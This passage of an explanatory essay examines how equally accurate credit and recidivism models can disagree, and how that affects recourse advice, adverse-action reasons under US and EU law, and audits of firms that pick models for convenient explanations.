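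The recidivism models also made many errors, which allowed them to disagree more. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. The COMPAS baseline misclassified 32.7% of cases, so the maximum discrepancy is 66.4%. For a credit model that misclassified 5% of applicants, the maximum would be 11%.

The choice of model affects some groups more than others. On the COMPAS data for violent rearrest, competing models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

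Two models can make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case and still give different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows an example in which one model estimates a case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk might accept an applicant with these estimates under both models but charge far more under the second.

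### Does advice survive a new model?

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to obtain a different decision. Using the model based on late payments, the bank might advise Ana to lower her late-payment value from 1.0 to 0.7, which would reduce her score to 1.4. If the bank switches to the model based on debt, and her debt has not changed when she reapplies, her score will be 1.8 and the bank will refuse her again even though she followed its advice.

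*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) measured how often such advice fails with neural networks. For each dataset, the researchers generated advice from one network and tested it on 100 others that differed from the original in either their random seed or one missing training case. The table shows the paper's results for advice that asked for the smallest total change and for advice revised by a method called Stable Neighbor Search.

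| Dataset | Smallest change fails, new seed | Smallest change fails, one case removed | Revised advice fails, new seed | Average size of change, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 41% | 7% | 1.33 and 3.40 |
| Home equity credit | 43% | 30% | 0% | 0.24 and 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 78% | 30% | 4% | 1.56 and 3.50 |

The smallest change takes an applicant just past the boundary between refusal and acceptance, and retraining moves that boundary. Stable Neighbor Search looks for a nearby point that the network accepts with more confidence and where its output changes less steeply. The revised advice never failed on these datasets when the network was retrained without one training case, but it required roughly two to seven times as much change. A larger change was not enough by itself, since the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation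 in failure rates across all the methods tested.

Advice is also more likely to work under a different model if it resembles the records of real people with good outcomes. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested this on two credit datasets, using competing models with error rates within five percentage points of the original's. Advice close to real records transferred better to the competing models in nearly every comparison, but it required larger changes.

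In one of their examples, a refused borrower had paid 30–59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. A method that minimized change produced advice to pay 30–59 days late only twice, but 60–89 days late twice instead of never. The method that stayed close to real records produced advice to have no late payments, which is more sensible but may take the borrower years to achieve.

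A lender could instead look for advice that satisfies many models at once. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested this with 24 linear models on the German Credit data and a limit on how much an applicant could change. On average, a change within the limit could satisfy a single model in 92.5% of cases, but one change could satisfy all 24 in only 57.2%. Most of this drop came from cases where at least one model had no change within the limit that would satisfy it. In 64.4% of cases, every model had such a change, though not always the same one, so requiring a common change accounts for only 7.2 points of the drop. With a limit two and a half times as high, Jabbari's method found a common change 99.7% of the time.

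The advice may still fail on models outside the 24. On Give Me Some Credit, Jabbari's method always found changes that worked for all 24 linear models, but those changes never worked for all of 50 further models. Another method, designed to protect against the whole Rashomon set, succeeded with the 50 models in 99% of cases. The test favored that method because the 50 models came from the same approximation of the set that it uses.

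Some groups are also better able to follow such advice than others. On Give Me Some Credit, the gap in success between applicants under 40 and older ones fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points when Jabbari doubled the limit. On COMPAS, doubling it widened the gap between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points. The uncertainty in these comparisons was often large.

These methods require more of applicants so that the lender can change its model freely. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object to this division of effort. In simulations on dozens of datasets, they found that more durable advice pushed people towards profiles that mostly had favourable outcomes in the data. They argue that these profiles usually reflect the majority's behaviour. More durable advice also tended to accompany a more unequal burden on different groups, although these were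 correlations across methods and settings.

They propose that the lender train several good replacement models and use the one that honours the most earlier advice. If a randomly chosen good model would accept a particular applicant with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently drawn models would do so is

$$
1-(1-p)^k
$$

With $p=0.5$ and ten models, the chance that Ana's advice remains valid under at least one of them is 99.9%. But the lender has to use the same model for everybody. If Ana's advice is valid only under half of the good models and another applicant's only under the other half, no single model keeps both valid. When Ganesh and colleagues chose one model for a whole population, more advice remained valid with ten candidates than with one, and more still with 100, but some advice failed even then.

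A lender could also promise to accept anyone who follows its advice within, say, a year, even if the new model would reject them. In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework for advice that stops working after the model changes.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, not just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a bank refuses Ana with the late-payments model, it must therefore name late payments, even though an equally accurate model would have given debt as the reason. Averaging the two models' explanations would list debt as a reason, although it played no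 part in her refusal.

The commentary allows more than one way of selecting reasons from a credit score. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for income and 10 for payment history. All applicants average 35 and 20, while those who just passed average 25 and 22. The applicant's larger shortfall is in income when compared with all applicants (15 points to 10), but in payment history when compared with those who just passed (12 points to 5). The lender could truthfully cite either factor, depending on which comparison it uses.

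A notice also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may list "length of residence" without stating whether the period was too short. If two models used that feature in opposite directions, their notices could be identical.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these duties to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In the Bureau's view, a lender could not use its model's complexity to excuse missing or vague reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) shows that the list also included a 2023 circular on the sample forms for refusal notices.

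The withdrawal removed guidance but did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. The notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) maintains that lawyers can still use it in consumer lawsuits.

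On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Providing a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may. That explanation describes the system that produced the assessment, so the same change in data might not have the same effect under a later model.

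Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a significant adverse decision is based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that score individuals' credit. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

It is unclear when applicants can first rely on Article 86. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so applicants may have to wait until December 2027.

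The American rules, the court's judgment and Article 86 all concern the decision the organization made with the system it used. None of them requires reasons that every good model would share.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

A firm can satisfy these laws and still choose the model whose explanation suits it best. If a bank expects criticism for refusing people because of debt, it can use the late-payments model and send accurate notices that never mention debt. This practice is called x-hacking. Woźnica and colleagues report that Sharma and others demonstrated it with auto-sklearn, a package that selects models automatically. Testing whether the notices are faithful to the model would not reveal x-hacking, because the notices accurately describe the model the bank chose.

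To detect whether a bank chose a model for its explanations, an auditor needs to know which other models the bank could have used. The bank could keep every model it trained, each model's accuracy on the same held-out cases, each model's explanations, and a dated record of the rule for choosing among them. An auditor would have reason to be suspicious if the bank passed over a more accurate model without giving a reason, or wrote the rule after seeing the explanations.

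An unusual explanation is weaker evidence that a bank chose its model dishonestly. If five out of 100 equally accurate models ignore debt, a bank choosing at random would pick one of them 5% of the time. The probability of picking such a model for three products in a row, with each choice made independently, would be only one in 8,000.

A bank could avoid leaving this evidence by restricting its search so that it never finds inconvenient models. An auditor with access to the training data could look for them independently, although a limited search may miss many. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that a company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling could help establish which model a company used, but it does not require the company to keep records of models it rejected.

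*The Attribution Impossibility* also claims that when features are collinear, using SHAP to look for proxy discrimination is no more reliable than a coin flip. This can be true when features are nearly interchangeable and the model is retrained, but an audit of the one model a bank has deployed need not depend on what other random seeds would have produced. An auditor can also compare approval rates between groups without working out how much each feature contributed.

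### Does the choice need a justification?

Accuracy cannot justify choosing the late-payments model over the debt model, because the two are equally accurate. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice should have a say in it and be able to contest the result. A lender's cutoff can also seem arbitrary, such as 1.5 instead of 1.49, but the lender can defend it by the losses it is willing to accept. If a random seed determined the choice of model, the lender has no comparable reason to give.

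In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Black, Raghavan and Barocas share the concern about arbitrary choices, but they also point out that when several models are equally accurate, a firm may be able to choose one that is less discriminatory. The firm then cannot defend the more discriminatory model by saying that accuracy required it.

The firm still has to find such a model and test it on new data. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of five percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and each gap is measured independently with a standard error of one point. The smallest measured gap would average about 2.5 points. If the firm chose the model with that measured gap, its gap in use would probably still be about five points.

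A fairness criterion can also leave many models to choose from. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues took the models within one percentage point of the best accuracy and looked for the smallest difference in accuracy between African-American defendants and others. They found that 102 of these models were within 1% of that smallest difference. Anyone choosing among the 102 would still need another reason to pick one, and the models' explanations could differ.

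A faithful account of the deployed model explains why the bank refused Ana, and the law requires that explanation. Others may say she is owed nothing more, since models the bank never used had no part in the decision. But she may also ask why the bank used that model, which the account does not explain.

That question matters most when her values are 0.2 lower and only the late-payments model rejects her. Late payments are then the true reason within the model, but she would have received the loan under the other model. With her actual values, both models reject her, so the choice of model affects only what she would have to change to be approved. The bank owes her the deployed model's reasons in both cases, but it has a stronger duty to justify its choice of model when the other model would have approved her.

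### Disclosure, human review and averaging

Marx and colleagues recommend reporting ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error. This would help regulators more than individual applicants, because a regulator could ask why a model with high ambiguity is in use. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing unstable explanations. It argues that Article 13 of the AI Act calls for such disclosure, because providers must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. However, the disclosure would go to the organization that uses the system, not to the people it assesses.

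In its notice, the bank could also tell Ana that late payments and debt together count against her under both models, and how long it will honour its advice. This would be more useful than a general warning that explanations are unstable, which would not tell her what to do. The notice would still have to name the deployed model's reasons.

A bank could also have staff review any applicant on whom good models disagree. With the two models in the example, that would be 3.4% of applicants. With an ambiguity of 44%, it would be nearly half, and the staff's decisions might be no more consistent than the models'.

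Marx and colleagues suggest that organizations consider giving people the favourable prediction when models disagree about them, or not using a model at all. If the bank in the example accepted everyone whom either model accepts, it would refuse about 21% of applicants instead of 23%. Adding models could only increase the number it accepts, so the bank would have to fix the list of models in advance. Acceptance is also not always in the applicant's interest, and Ganesh and colleagues warn that a loan can be predatory if the borrower is very unlikely to repay it.

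If the bank used the average of the two models, $x_1+x_2$, Ana's score would be 1.9, and both late payments and debt would be true reasons for refusing her. She could reach the cutoff of 1.5 by lowering either feature by 0.4 or each by 0.2. Averaging does not remove close cases, because an applicant with both values 0.2 lower than Ana's would only just get the loan. Averaging many retrained models makes the decision depend less on the random seed, but the bank still has to justify its choice of data, features and model class.
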